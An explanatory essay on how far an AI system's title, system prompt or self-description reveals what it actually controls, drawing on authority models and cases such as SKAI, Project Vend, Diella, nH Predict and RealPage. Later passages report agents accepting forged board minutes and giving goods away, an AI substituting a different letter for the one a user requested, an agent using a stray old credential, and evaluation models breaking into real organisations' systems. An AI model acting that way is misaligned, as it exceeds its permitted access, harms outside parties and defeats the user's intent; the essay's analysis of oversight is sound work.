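# Does an AI system's title, system prompt or self-description show what it actually controls?

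## What does it mean for an AI system to control a decision?

Organisations use AI systems to screen job applicants, assess loans, schedule shifts and file expenses. Someone who wants to know how much such a system decides will usually start from a description of it, and three kinds are readily available. The organisation gives the system a role label, a title or function such as "assistant", "adviser" or "board member". The deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the system to use, writes a system prompt. This is standing text that a language model receives before any user's message, and it sets out the model's role, rules and surroundings. The model also gives self-reports, which are its answers to questions about its own abilities, limits and past actions.

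An AI system's title shows how the organisation wants staff, customers or regulators to regard it. People sometimes choose the title before they have seen the system work, and they can change it without changing the software. A system prompt is better evidence of what the deployer intended, and it shapes the model's behaviour, but it is only part of the system. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent (a language model connected to tools it can act with) into four components: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment, which includes the files and systems the agent can reach. The system prompt belongs to the harness. In Anthropic's example of an agent that handles receipts from a business trip, the harness might contain a rule never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation, but the agent's tools determine whether it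 can submit anything at all. A self-description is evidence of what the model produces when someone asks. It may be accurate if the model has the relevant records in its input, but otherwise it may be a plausible guess.

To check any of these descriptions, we first have to decide what "control" means. People use the word for at least four things, and a system can have some of them without the others.

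### Rights, permissions, supervision and influence

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, given by law, contract or company rules. It applies to particular actions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) lists proposing, recommending, executing, approving and stopping separately, so a system may have the right to propose but not to approve.

An agent's permissions are what its credentials, tools and network settings allow it to do. In some of Anthropic's products, users set permissions for each action, choosing "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". An agent's permissions often don't match its rights. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system may have more technical access than it is authorised to use, and that a written restriction works only where procedures and technical controls enforce it. For example, an agent instructed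 only to read customer records has permission to edit them, but not the right, if its credentials allow editing. The reverse can also happen, such as when company rules authorise a system to issue refunds but nobody has connected it to the payment system.

How much an agent does without supervision is also distinct from how much it is able to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) compares an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background unwatched with one that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback. In the paper's scheme, an agent with the same model, tools and computer can have any of five levels of autonomy, depending on whether its user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Usage data point in a similar direction. Among the longest sessions of Claude Code, a programming agent,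 Anthropic found that the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that existing models could work alone for longer than they do in practice.

A system's influence on a decision is how much the decision would change if someone changed or withheld the system's output. A system that only writes memos, under constant supervision and with no right to decide anything, can still have a great deal of influence. Influence comes in degrees, and control is at the upper end. A system controls a decision when the outcome regularly follows its output and nobody, in practice, overrides it. Control in this sense is also called real authority, which means the effective say over a decision, regardless of who has the right to make it.

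### Influence as a counterfactual

The definition of influence compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) makes this precise for the influence of documents on a language model, and the same form applies to people. The researchers ask a model a question and supply several pieces of information, each supporting a known answer. After recording the model's answer, they remove one piece, keep everything else fixed, and sample four new answers. The removed piece had influence if the original answer matched the one it supported and few of the new answers do. It had no influence if the original answer did not match, or if enough of the new answers still match. They leave cases between the two thresholds undecided.

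Consider a case in which an AI system recommends refusing a loan and the loan officer refuses it. If she would have refused it without the recommendation, the recommendation had no influence on that case. The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the human decision matches the AI recommendation, therefore cannot measure influence on its own.

*Did the Model Use That?* also counts a piece of information as non-influential when it changes the answer in a direction other than the one it suggests, for instance by prompting a correction. This definition of influence seems too narrow for questions of control. If an officer distrusts the adviser and reliably does the opposite of what it recommends, its recommendations still determine her decisions.

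Withholding a system's output tests something different from changing it. Suppose an AI adviser recommends refusing an application, and the officer signs the refusal without reading the file. If the recommendation were withheld, she would have to read the file and might still refuse, but if it were changed to "approve", she would sign the approval. Withholding the output measures what the system adds to an officer working alone, while changing it measures whether anyone would catch a different output. Assessing control usually requires both tests. Even then, removing one input at a time misses backups. If two scoring tools flag the same applicant and either flag would be enough for a refusal, removing one flag doesn't change the outcome, even though the two tools together determined it.

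### Aghion and Tirole's model

A party can control decisions without having the right to make them. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) define formal authority as "the right to decide" and real authority as "the effective control over decisions". They observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, and that top executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions below them propose. They attribute this gap between formal and real authority to differences in information.

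Their model has a superior, who holds the formal authority, and a subordinate. They have at least three possible projects, which look identical at the start. Each would bring the superior some profit and the subordinate some private benefit, and at least one is so bad that a person who didn't know the payoffs would rather do nothing than pick at random. The superior investigates and learns all the payoffs with probability *E*; otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate does the same with probability *e*, and proposes a project if he learns the payoffs. The superior picks the project she prefers if she knows the payoffs, even if he proposed a different one, and otherwise accepts his proposal because a project she chose herself might turn out worse. If neither knows the payoffs, no project goes ahead.

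So the subordinate has real authority when he knows the payoffs and she does not, which happens with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Aghion and Tirole do not name this product, (1 − *E*)*e*, but it appears in the superior's expected payoff, *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*), where *B* is her profit from her own favourite project, *αB* is her expected profit from his, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of her investigating. If the superior rarely investigates (*E* = 0.1) and the subordinate is well informed (*e* = 0.9), his real authority is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so he effectively decides 81% of the time despite having no formal authority. She makes the choice herself in 10% of cases, and in the remaining 9% nothing happens.

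The result depends on the superior being willing to accept the subordinate's proposal. Their interests can differ, but his favourite project must leave her better off, on average, than no project. The model ensures this by setting *α* above zero. Aghion and Tirole describe a situation where the result fails. If one of the projects he might propose would harm her, an uninformed superior can refuse to sign until he produces verifiable evidence that rules that project out. A signatory who has not studied the case therefore keeps some power, provided she insists on reasons she can check.

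*E* and *e* depend on how hard each party chooses to work. The superior investigates more when she has more at stake, when she trusts the subordinate less, and when he is less often informed. The subordinate puts in less effort the more she interferes. Anything that makes it harder for her to investigate moves real authority down the hierarchy. Overload does this because a superior with many subordinates has less attention for each. Urgency does too, because she can make only a cursory check, or none, before the project loses its value. If *E* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while *e* stays at 0.9, the subordinate's real authority rises from 0.45 to 0.81, with no change in anyone's job title. In the model *e* would rise too, so the true shift would be larger.

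Software can take the subordinate's place in Aghion and Tirole's model, with one difference. Their subordinate admits ignorance when he has learned nothing, because a blind proposal might hurt him too. A scoring tool may return a score for every file, even when it has no basis for one. If the superior accepts the score whenever she has not looked herself, the tool's real authority is close to 1 − *E*, here 0.9, regardless of how good its scores are.

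### Who should have the last word

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, rebuild the model for an employer who must give the final decision either to a worker or to an AI system. The AI learns the payoffs with some probability at no extra cost. The worker has to make an effort. Call the AI's probability *q* and the worker's *h* (the original uses *E* and *e*, which would invite confusion with the superior and subordinate above). An informed AI picks the employer's favourite project, worth *βb* to the worker, while the worker's own favourite is worth *b*. The worker then chooses effort so that its marginal cost equals

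- (1 − *βq*)*b* if the worker has the final decision;
- (1 − *q*)*b* if the AI has it.

Since *β* is at most 1, people work at least as hard when they make the final decision as when the AI does. When the AI decides, they are tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel", in the paper's phrase. But even when the worker decides, effort falls as the AI improves. With the simplest cost function that Athey and colleagues use, and *b* = 1, a worker who makes the final decision has *h* = 1 − *βq*. If *β* is 0.5, the worker learns the payoffs 80% of the time when the AI has *q* = 0.4, but only 60% of the time when it has *q* = 0.8.

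On Aghion and Tirole's measure, the AI's proposal prevails when the AI is informed and the worker is not. With these figures, the probability of that is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for the weaker system and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for the stronger. Doubling the AI's ability therefore quadruples its real authority, while the worker keeps formal authority in both cases.

An employer might therefore prefer a worse AI, and Athey and colleagues distinguish four cases. "Replacement" AI is strong, has authority over the decision, and is worth improving. With "augmentation" AI, people decide and their effort barely responds to the AI, so it is also worth improving. "Unreliable" AI has authority over the decision but performs below what is technically feasible, so people keep making an effort for the cases it misses. With "antagonistic" AI, people decide, but the AI favours choices they dislike, so they investigate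 to avoid following its recommendation. The analysis is theoretical and uses no data. It assumes that workers respond to incentives as the equations require, but professional pride or fear of liability might keep an officer reading files even when the AI is very good. The basic version also assumes that an informed AI serves the employer perfectly, and only an extension on bias relaxes this assumption.

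*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) draws from both models the practical question of whether the worker who does the task can act on the AI's output or whether the output goes to a supervisor who holds the formal authority. A firm can change this arrangement without altering the software.

### Acting, recommending, filtering, framing

An AI system can affect an outcome by four routes, and only one of them needs permission to change anything in the world.

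An AI system most plainly controls a decision when it carries out the action itself, such as sending an email, moving money or editing a record. Sometimes it determines the content of an action and leaves the final step to a person. In one condition of an experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), 60 people worked with an AI on a cancellation letter, and the AI substituted a letter of suspension. Forty-five of them sent the substitute, seven sent a letter that really cancelled, and eight sent nothing. When the AI complied with the request, 88.3% sent a faithful cancellation. The researchers measured participants' intentions only after sending, so it is unclear from the data how many had noticed the switch. Whether or not they noticed, a record that a person pressed "send" would be little evidence of who determined the content.

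Words like "adviser" suggest that a system influences decisions by recommending, and the strength of that influence depends on how hard it is to disagree. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. Clinicians treated questioning the output as part of the job. In the management cases, following the output was the norm and departing from it required a justification. A recruiting director said that once the recommendation was there, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Lee and colleagues class such a system as a "manager", although it produces only recommendations. Sixteen interviews can show how the work felt to these people, but not how often a recommendation changed an outcome. The distinction is still useful, and *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*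 (2026) draws it for a single set of recommendations, which staff may question in one arrangement but must justify overriding in another.

Filtering works earlier, by determining which options reach a person. In a hypothetical example from an article in the trade publication Chief Talent Officer, a job attracts 600 applicants. A screening tool ranks them and removes the 450 it rates weakest before the hiring manager opens her list. She reads the remaining 150 applications, interviews eight people and offers one of them the job. Her *E* is zero for the 450 removed applicants, because she cannot overrule a rejection she never sees. The tool determined which applicants she considered, but it did not influence the offer if she would have chosen the same person from all 600.

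The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence on hiring tools from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them thought their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that in practice the tools were making them. In one case study, a manager was trained to review every candidate's score, shown as red, amber or green, but concentrates on the greens, may look at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. In the same hiring round, then, the tool advises on some candidates and effectively rejects others. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* makes clear that the exercise was not an audit, so the findings do not show how common this is among employers in general.

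Filters that only apply a fixed rule deserve less suspicion. Employers also ask yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and the ICO's *Key findings* distinguishes these from tools that evaluate people. A program enforcing a fixed rule does determine who goes through, but whoever wrote the rule controls the decision. When a system filters by fit score, its own assessment determines who goes through. Organisations can move from giving a tool little control to giving it a lot without ever deciding to. In Chief Talent Officer's account, a tool begins by summarising CVs, then ranks them. Someone adds a cutoff because the volume is overwhelming, and eventually the cutoff triggers rejection emails.

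Framing changes how the options look without removing any of them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes how systems define what a decision is about before anyone makes it, by representing need as a predicted cost, merit as a score and risk as a probability. An accurate summary of a loan file may open with one missed payment or with ten years of punctual ones. Framing is hard to measure because there is no neutral summary to compare with. It also undermines the idea of an informed superior, since an officer who knows an applicant only from the system's summary has no independent information with which to overrule the system.

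### One credit adviser, two branches

A bank employee may use an AI credit assessment to decide on a loan. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) warns that people in such positions may rubber-stamp a prepared decision because they lack time, context or skill. The lender in the following example is invented.

A lender has two branches, which use the same software under the same role label, "credit adviser". In the system prompt, which is also the same in both, the lender describes the model as an adviser to the loan officer and reserves every decision for her. The model has no permission to release money or write to customers. For each application, it recommends approval or refusal and briefly summarizes its reasons. An officer signs every decision.

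In Branch A, the officer reads the application and writes down her own view before she sees the recommendation. She has time to call the applicant, and she can depart from the recommendation without explaining why.

In Branch B, the officer opens a decision form that is already filled in with the recommendation. The adviser's summary comes first, and the application is on a second screen. To depart from the recommendation, she must write a justification for her manager, and she still has more files to review. Both branches keep the same three entries for every loan: the recommendation, the decision and the officer's signature.

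## Do titles such as "chief executive", "board member" or "adviser" match what the system decides?

The invented lender used the label "credit adviser" for two different arrangements, and it was accurate in Branch A but misleading in Branch B. Real organisations have both overstated and understated what their AI systems decide. Some have made a system a "board member", "chief executive" or "minister" when there is little sign that it decides anything important. Others call a system a guide or a source of recommendations, while critics allege that staff have little choice but to follow it.

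### SKAI, a board member "with voting rights"

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, owns some of the country's largest companies in oil and gas, mining, transport and energy. On 2 October 2025 it presented an AI system called SKAI to the president at a technology forum in Astana. Its press release, *First in the Region* (2025), called SKAI the region's first "digital independent member of the Board of Directors with voting rights". SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and the fund has given it internal documents, including the board's decisions from 2008 onwards. Marabai (2025) repeated the voting claim for Euronews in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, writing that the new director "gets a vote", and Khodjayev (2025), in *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights*, described it as "complete with voting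 rights".

SKAI's vote needs rules on which matters it covers, who fills in the ballot, and whether that ballot counts towards a quorum or a majority. Samruk-Kazyna has announced the vote, but its press release doesn't include these rules. The chapter *Board of Directors and its Committees* in the fund's annual report for 2025 doesn't include them either. It gives the board's general rule of a simple majority and records that SKAI attended six of the seven meetings since it joined, but it doesn't give SKAI's votes.

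The missing rules matter because this board usually votes without meeting in person. It held 21 meetings in 2025, and in 16 of them the members voted by ballot instead. The lawyer Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, asks who would sign SKAI's ballot in an absentee vote and whether SKAI would count towards the quorum. People have to upload the papers, configure the system's participation and sign on its behalf. Ospanov notes that this might count as delegation, which Kazakh company law forbids to directors. The same law allows only "a natural person" to sit on a board. The fund told an association of minority shareholders that a special statute lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board's members. Ospanov replies that this provision settles who elects the directors but not who is eligible. He does not contest the appointment itself, but he advises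 investors to get written assurances of compensation in case a court invalidates a decision in which SKAI took part.

Official descriptions of SKAI have been more modest since the launch. In 2026 the state railway company KTZ drafted a document for a stock exchange listing in Hong Kong. Its chapter on KTZ's owner, *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, lists the fund's directors and describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis", without mentioning a vote. The fund also seems to have stopped calling SKAI "independent". According to Ospanov, the fund notified the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange that SKAI had joined as an independent director. But Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, a chapter of its sustainability report, counts four independent directors, all human, and lists SKAI simply as a member. The fund calls SKAI a "platform" in Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic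 Tool* and a "new tool" in the digitalisation appendix of Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025*, although the press release that described SKAI's voting rights had already used the phrase "new tool".

The official count of board members still includes SKAI. KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025), a notice from the stock exchange, reported that the board had six people after a director left on 25 September 2025. SKAI joined the next day. Another director joined in December and left in March, and his successor joined in April 2026. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) then gave the total as "eight people", which is correct only if one of the eight is SKAI.

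Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* is the one public account of SKAI at work. It describes SKAI's first meeting and again uses the phrase "voting rights". The prime minister, who chairs the board, stressed the fund's duty to support domestic producers. SKAI then supplied the figures: purchases from them had risen 75% in nine months, to 721 billion tenge, and would significantly exceed the plan for the year. The account does not mention any vote by SKAI. A finance department could have produced the same figures, although whoever chooses the figures a board sees has some influence through framing.

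SKAI also has no seat on the Audit Committee or the Nomination and Remuneration Committee, which examine questions before the board votes. The Audit Committee, which only independent directors may join, dealt with 51 matters in 2025. Staff may well have used SKAI to prepare papers for these committees, but any influence it had that way came from its analysis, not its title.

### What one vote is worth

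Suppose that the board does count SKAI's vote. With eight members and a simple majority, a motion needs five votes. SKAI's vote changes the result only when exactly four of the other seven members are in favour, because the motion then passes with SKAI's support and fails without it. If each of the seven is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest, there are 2⁷ = 128 equally likely patterns of votes, and 35 of them have exactly four in favour. The probability that SKAI's vote is pivotal is therefore

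C(7,4) / 2⁷ = 35/128 ≈ 27%.

Every other member has the same 27% share. If the chair's vote broke ties, SKAI's share would fall to 30/128, or about 23%. If nobody counts SKAI's ballot, its share is 0%, though the title "board member" would look the same from outside.

Measures of voting power conventionally assume random voting, but management usually brings a board proposals that it expects to pass. If each of the other seven members approves a motion with probability 0.95, the chance that exactly four are in favour is 35 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05³, or about 0.4%. On such a board SKAI would decide roughly one motion in 280.

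The calculation changes more when other directors follow SKAI's recommendations. Suppose one director always does, while the remaining six vote at random. The two votes together are pivotal when three or four of the six are in favour, which happens in 35 of 64 voting patterns, or about 55% of the time. That one follower doubles SKAI's influence. If SKAI loses its vote but keeps the follower, seven people decide by a majority of four. SKAI's recommendation is then pivotal when the other six split evenly, which happens in 20 of 64 patterns, or about 31% of the time. An adviser with no vote therefore has more influence if one director always follows it than a voting member has if no one does.

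People may therefore be wrong to focus on the vote. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana, a news agency that covers Central Asia, that SKAI's single vote is not decisive and that people will write its prompts, which outsiders will never see. If directors rely on SKAI's analysis, whoever frames the questions has some control over the answers. Outside the boardroom, Samruk-Kazyna runs more than 35 AI agents in areas such as procurement, finance and investment, and it aims to make up to 70% of decisions "with AI support" within two years. That target measures how often people use the software, so it could be met even if the software never changed a decision.

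### Seymour Cash, chief executive of a vending business

More is known about an AI chief executive, because the company that appointed it was running an experiment and published the results. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's offices run by an agent called Claudius, a modified version of the Claude model. In the first phase Claudius lost money, partly because it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added another agent, named Seymour Cash, as CEO to manage Claudius.

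The title came with some formal authority. Claudius had to report to Seymour Cash, which had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week. In one message, Seymour Cash wrote that all financial decisions needed the CEO's approval and that no price could give a margin below 50%.

After Seymour Cash became CEO, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money in spite of the CEO.

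A manager that approves 89% of requests may still have influence, because it may deter bad requests. Claudius may have stopped making requests that were likely to be refused, which would fit the drop in discounts. But the drop could also have come from other changes over the same period, when Anthropic gave the shop newer models, better tools and new instructions, and customers grew tired of haggling. There was no parallel shop without a CEO for comparison.

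The agents' individual decisions are more telling. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius saw no problem and the CEO called the idea "brilliant", until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The two agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. In Aghion and Tirole's account, a superior keeps real authority by finding things out for herself. A superior that reads the same messages with the same model as its subordinate learns little that is new, whatever its title.

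Anthropic credits the improvement largely to procedure. Its staff prompted Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them to a customer. Claudius also had no access to a payment interface, so it had to go to a human before buying anything, and no instruction from its CEO could change that.

People could also persuade the agents to give the title to someone else. While employees were voting on a name for the CEO, one of them convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had backed a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. Claudius eventually announced that Mihir had been elected CEO of the business, and the project's overseers had to restore Seymour Cash as CEO.

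Anthropic later handed a version of the shop to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who mounted a more elaborate attack. Joanna Stern described it in the paper in December 2025. Her colleague Katherine Long drew up a document purporting to show that the shop was a public-benefit company with a mission to bring fun to the newsroom. She added forged minutes of a board meeting at which the board suspended Seymour Cash's approval powers and stopped all sales for profit. The agents conferred, accepted the documents as genuine, and gave the goods away. A human chief executive would probably have known whether she had a board, but Seymour Cash's authority rested on text in its input, so anyone who could add convincing text could revoke it.

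### Diella, minister for public procurement

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet responsible for public procurement, a field with a long history of corruption in the country. He promised that Diella would gradually take over decisions on tenders and that the process would become completely free of corruption.

The virtual minister's title overstates its legal authority. Albania's constitution requires a minister to be eligible for election to parliament, which means being an adult citizen. President Bajram Begaj's decree made Prime Minister Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so formal authority stayed with him. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional and said it would go to the Constitutional Court.

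Diella's documented work was also more modest than its title suggests. Since January 2025 it had been a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helped citizens find services and obtain official documents. When Rama announced the promotion, the government did not explain what human oversight Diella's procurement decisions would have. Without a published account of which tenders Diella assessed and what officials did with the assessments, the title is evidence of what the government intended, but not of Diella's influence on procurement.

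The people who build and maintain such a system can also influence it. Diella came from AKSHI, the state agency that runs Albania's digital services. In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors accused the agency's director and her deputy of rigging tenders, and a court placed both under house arrest. The allegations concern the agency's own contracts, not anything Diella did. They still undermine the idea that a machine removes people from procurement, because people chose Diella's data, rules and suppliers.

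### nH Predict, a "guide" to the length of a stay

Labels that understate a system's role are harder to check, because organisations rarely publicise power they say their software lacks. Much of the evidence comes from plaintiffs in lawsuits and from former employees, who both have reasons to overstate the system's role.

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, developed a program called nH Predict for patients who go from hospital to a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. The program predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing their age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities with the records of millions of earlier patients. UnitedHealth describes the program as a guide that helps inform families and care providers. The company maintains that nobody uses the program to make coverage decisions, that these decisions follow the criteria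 of Medicare (the public insurance programme for older people), and that physicians make every decision to refuse payment.

In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in the health publication STAT that managers had set naviHealth's clinical staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the program predicted, down from 3%. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to an average, an employee could keep one patient longer by sending another home sooner, but she couldn't keep her patients longer in general, even if she thought the program systematically underestimated what they needed.

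UnitedHealth's defence can be true even if the target existed. A physician may sign every refusal, but a case manager under pressure to match the prediction may already have decided which cases to send to the physician and with what recommendation. The physician then has formal authority, and the program's real authority depends on how often the physician looks beyond the file. Ross and Herman's reporting is good evidence of the pressure on staff, but it doesn't show how many stays would have lasted longer without the prediction.

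In the same month, families of patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota, in a case named after the estate of Gene Lokken. They allege that the insurer used nH Predict in place of physicians' judgement and disciplined employees who departed from it. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and that those who do win more than 90% of the time. If so few people appeal, almost every refusal would stand, whether or not it was correct. The share of all refusals that were wrong could still be well below 90%, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

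A US Senate subcommittee found in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, refused 10.9% of requests for this type of care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The insurer was automating parts of its review in those years, but other things changed too, so the rise cannot be attributed to nH Predict alone.

In February 2025 the judge, John Tunheim, dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith go forward. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and he reasoned that a court could consider whether the company had kept that promise without ruling on Medicare law. He did not find that the program had made any decision, which the families still had to prove.

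### RealPage's rent "recommendations"

The Texas company RealPage sells software that proposes a rent for each flat in a landlord's buildings, often daily. RealPage calls these recommendations, and landlords are free to reject them. In October 2022 Heather Vogell reported in ProPublica that, according to former RealPage employees, landlords adopted as many as 90% of the suggestions. Tenants who sued the company alleged a rate of 80% to 90%. RealPage has called such figures exaggerated and put the rate at around half.

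Neither figure measures the software's influence. An agreement rate includes landlords who would have charged the same rent anyway, and it can leave out landlords who moved only part of the way toward the recommendation. Suppose a landlord would have charged $1,900 on her own, the software proposes $2,000, and she settles on $1,980. The records would count that as a rejected recommendation, although the software moved the rent four-fifths of the way to its proposal. The software could therefore have a great deal of influence on rents even if RealPage's lower figure is accurate.

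The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024. Their complaint gives more detail on how hard it was to reject a recommended price. They alleged that a property manager who wanted to reject a price had to give a business reason, that RealPage's pricing advisers would discuss these rejections with the landlord, and that the company urged customers to turn on a feature that accepted recommendations automatically. This resembles Branch B of the invented lender, where saying no took more work than saying yes. With automatic acceptance on, nobody reviews a price that falls within the landlord's limits, so "recommendation" is the wrong word for it.

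RealPage's software drew on confidential data from competing landlords, and the government's main allegation was that this helped them keep rents up together. RealPage replied that its customers make their own pricing decisions and that the software can recommend lower rents as well as higher ones. That only partly answers the allegation, because the software might still raise rents across a city if enough landlords usually followed its recommendations, even if each was free to refuse them.

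RealPage and the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement in November 2025. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty to the government. It agreed that the software would not use competitors' confidential data when setting prices, and that it would train its models on such data only once the data was at least a year old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that had limited price cuts or aligned the prices of competing landlords, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. The terms restrict the software's data and features, but RealPage can still call the outputs recommendations.

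### Why organisations inflate some titles and deflate others

Giving a system a grand title is an easy way to attract attention. Samruk-Kazyna unveiled SKAI a month after Kazakhstan's president had set a goal of making the country fully digital within three years, and IT specialists who spoke to Fergana dismissed the appointment as a publicity stunt. Earlier, in 2014, the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board with a vote on investments. Three years later the firm's managing partner told the Nikkei Asian Review that VITAL had observer status. Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company called its own system, Aiden Insight, a non-voting observer from the start.

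Inflated titles can also make human decisions look impartial. Rama presented Diella as a cure for corruption, and the Kazakh government claims that SKAI's independence reduces "the influence of human factors" on the fund. If people still make the decisions, a machine's title doesn't make those decisions more neutral, and whoever loses a contract may blame the machine instead of the people who decided.

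Companies have a reason to describe a system as advisory when they could be held liable for what it decides. In 2024, Medicare's administrators told insurers that an algorithm may assist a coverage decision, but that the decision must be based on the individual patient's circumstances. An insurer therefore has good reason to call its program a guide. A pricing company accused of coordinating competitors has an equally good reason to stress that each customer sets its own prices. These descriptions may be true, but the companies would have the same reason to give them if they were false, so they are weak evidence either way of how much the system decides.

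Differences in audience probably explain some of the changes in SKAI's description. Samruk-Kazyna announced voting rights at a technology forum, while KTZ wrote "on a pilot basis" for investors, who can hold a company liable for misleading statements. Time also passed between the two statements, so the fund's view of SKAI may have become more modest with experience.

In 2021, when rents were rising at record speed, a RealPage executive told an industry audience that he thought the company's software was "driving it, quite honestly". After RealPage was sued over the software, its position was that landlords set the rents.

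## Does the system prompt show what an agent can reach?

A company has a practical reason to make a system prompt accurate, because the model relies on it to do its work. Role labels have a different audience of customers, investors and sometimes judges. But a company can still easily misdescribe an agent's reach in the prompt, because it sets the agent's actual access separately.

### Tools, credentials, networks and approvals

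A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a request in a fixed format, naming a tool and the details to pass to it, and the software around the model runs the tool. If the tool tries to change a record in a database, the database first checks the credentials attached to the tool's request. The database never receives the system prompt, so the prompt can't make it accept or reject a request.

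What an agent can reach depends first on its tools. Even a few tools can let it reach a lot if one of them is a shell, a program that runs any command a person could type at the computer. An agent with a shell can often build a tool that the deployer left out.

Credentials determine how much each tool can do. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an owner who lets an agent read a Google calendar by issuing a read-only token. Google's servers enforce that limit whatever the agent attempts. But according to Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model*, service accounts, which belong to software rather than people, often have long-lived keys and broad rights because companies designed them for permanent jobs such as payroll. An agent that uses such an account gets all of its rights, including those its task doesn't need. Agents also find credentials that nobody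 meant to give them. DZone, a website for software developers, blames the downfall of a business called PocketOS on an agent that found an old credential while fixing an unrelated bug.

File and network settings determine which folders, machines and websites the agent can reach. If a firewall blocks outgoing connections, the model's attempts to make one will fail.

An approval step limits an agent only if software holds the action until a person agrees. If the deployer just writes "ask before you send" in the prompt, the model may well ask, but it can still send the email without an answer. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports advice from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. They write that "the model is never the control" and recommend software that checks every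 tool call and refuses anything the deployer has not expressly allowed, with a person approving high-impact actions however confident the model is. AWS sells security products, so it has an interest in this advice, but the reasoning holds whoever supplies the software.

### When the prompt and the permissions disagree

Suppose an online shop's prompt for its support agent includes "you may only read customer records" and "you can refund orders up to £50". The agent's account can in fact edit the records, and nobody has connected a refund tool. The shop will probably discover the missing tool within days, because customers will complain when the model promises refunds, or even says it has paid them, and no money arrives.

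Nobody complains about permissions an agent doesn't use, so deployers have to look for excess permissions deliberately. As long as the model obeys its instructions, its action log contains only reads, and the shop's managers may conclude that it cannot write. They find out otherwise when the model misunderstands a task or a customer talks it into changing an address. A stranger can also plant instructions in an email that the agent has to process. Shapira and colleagues argue that this weakness is structural, because a model receives both instructions and data as text in its input and has no reliable way to authenticate either.

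### Anthropic's tests with "no internet access"

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had given its models false information about what they could reach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in the prompts that the environment was a simulation and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environments. Some of the models got into the systems of real organisations while searching for the hidden information.

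Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six runs, about 0.004% of the total, a model had gained unauthorised access. Three organisations were victims, one of them in four runs, and the two that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. The percentage is not the chance that a model will misuse an open connection, because the total includes runs in which the model never tried to use it.

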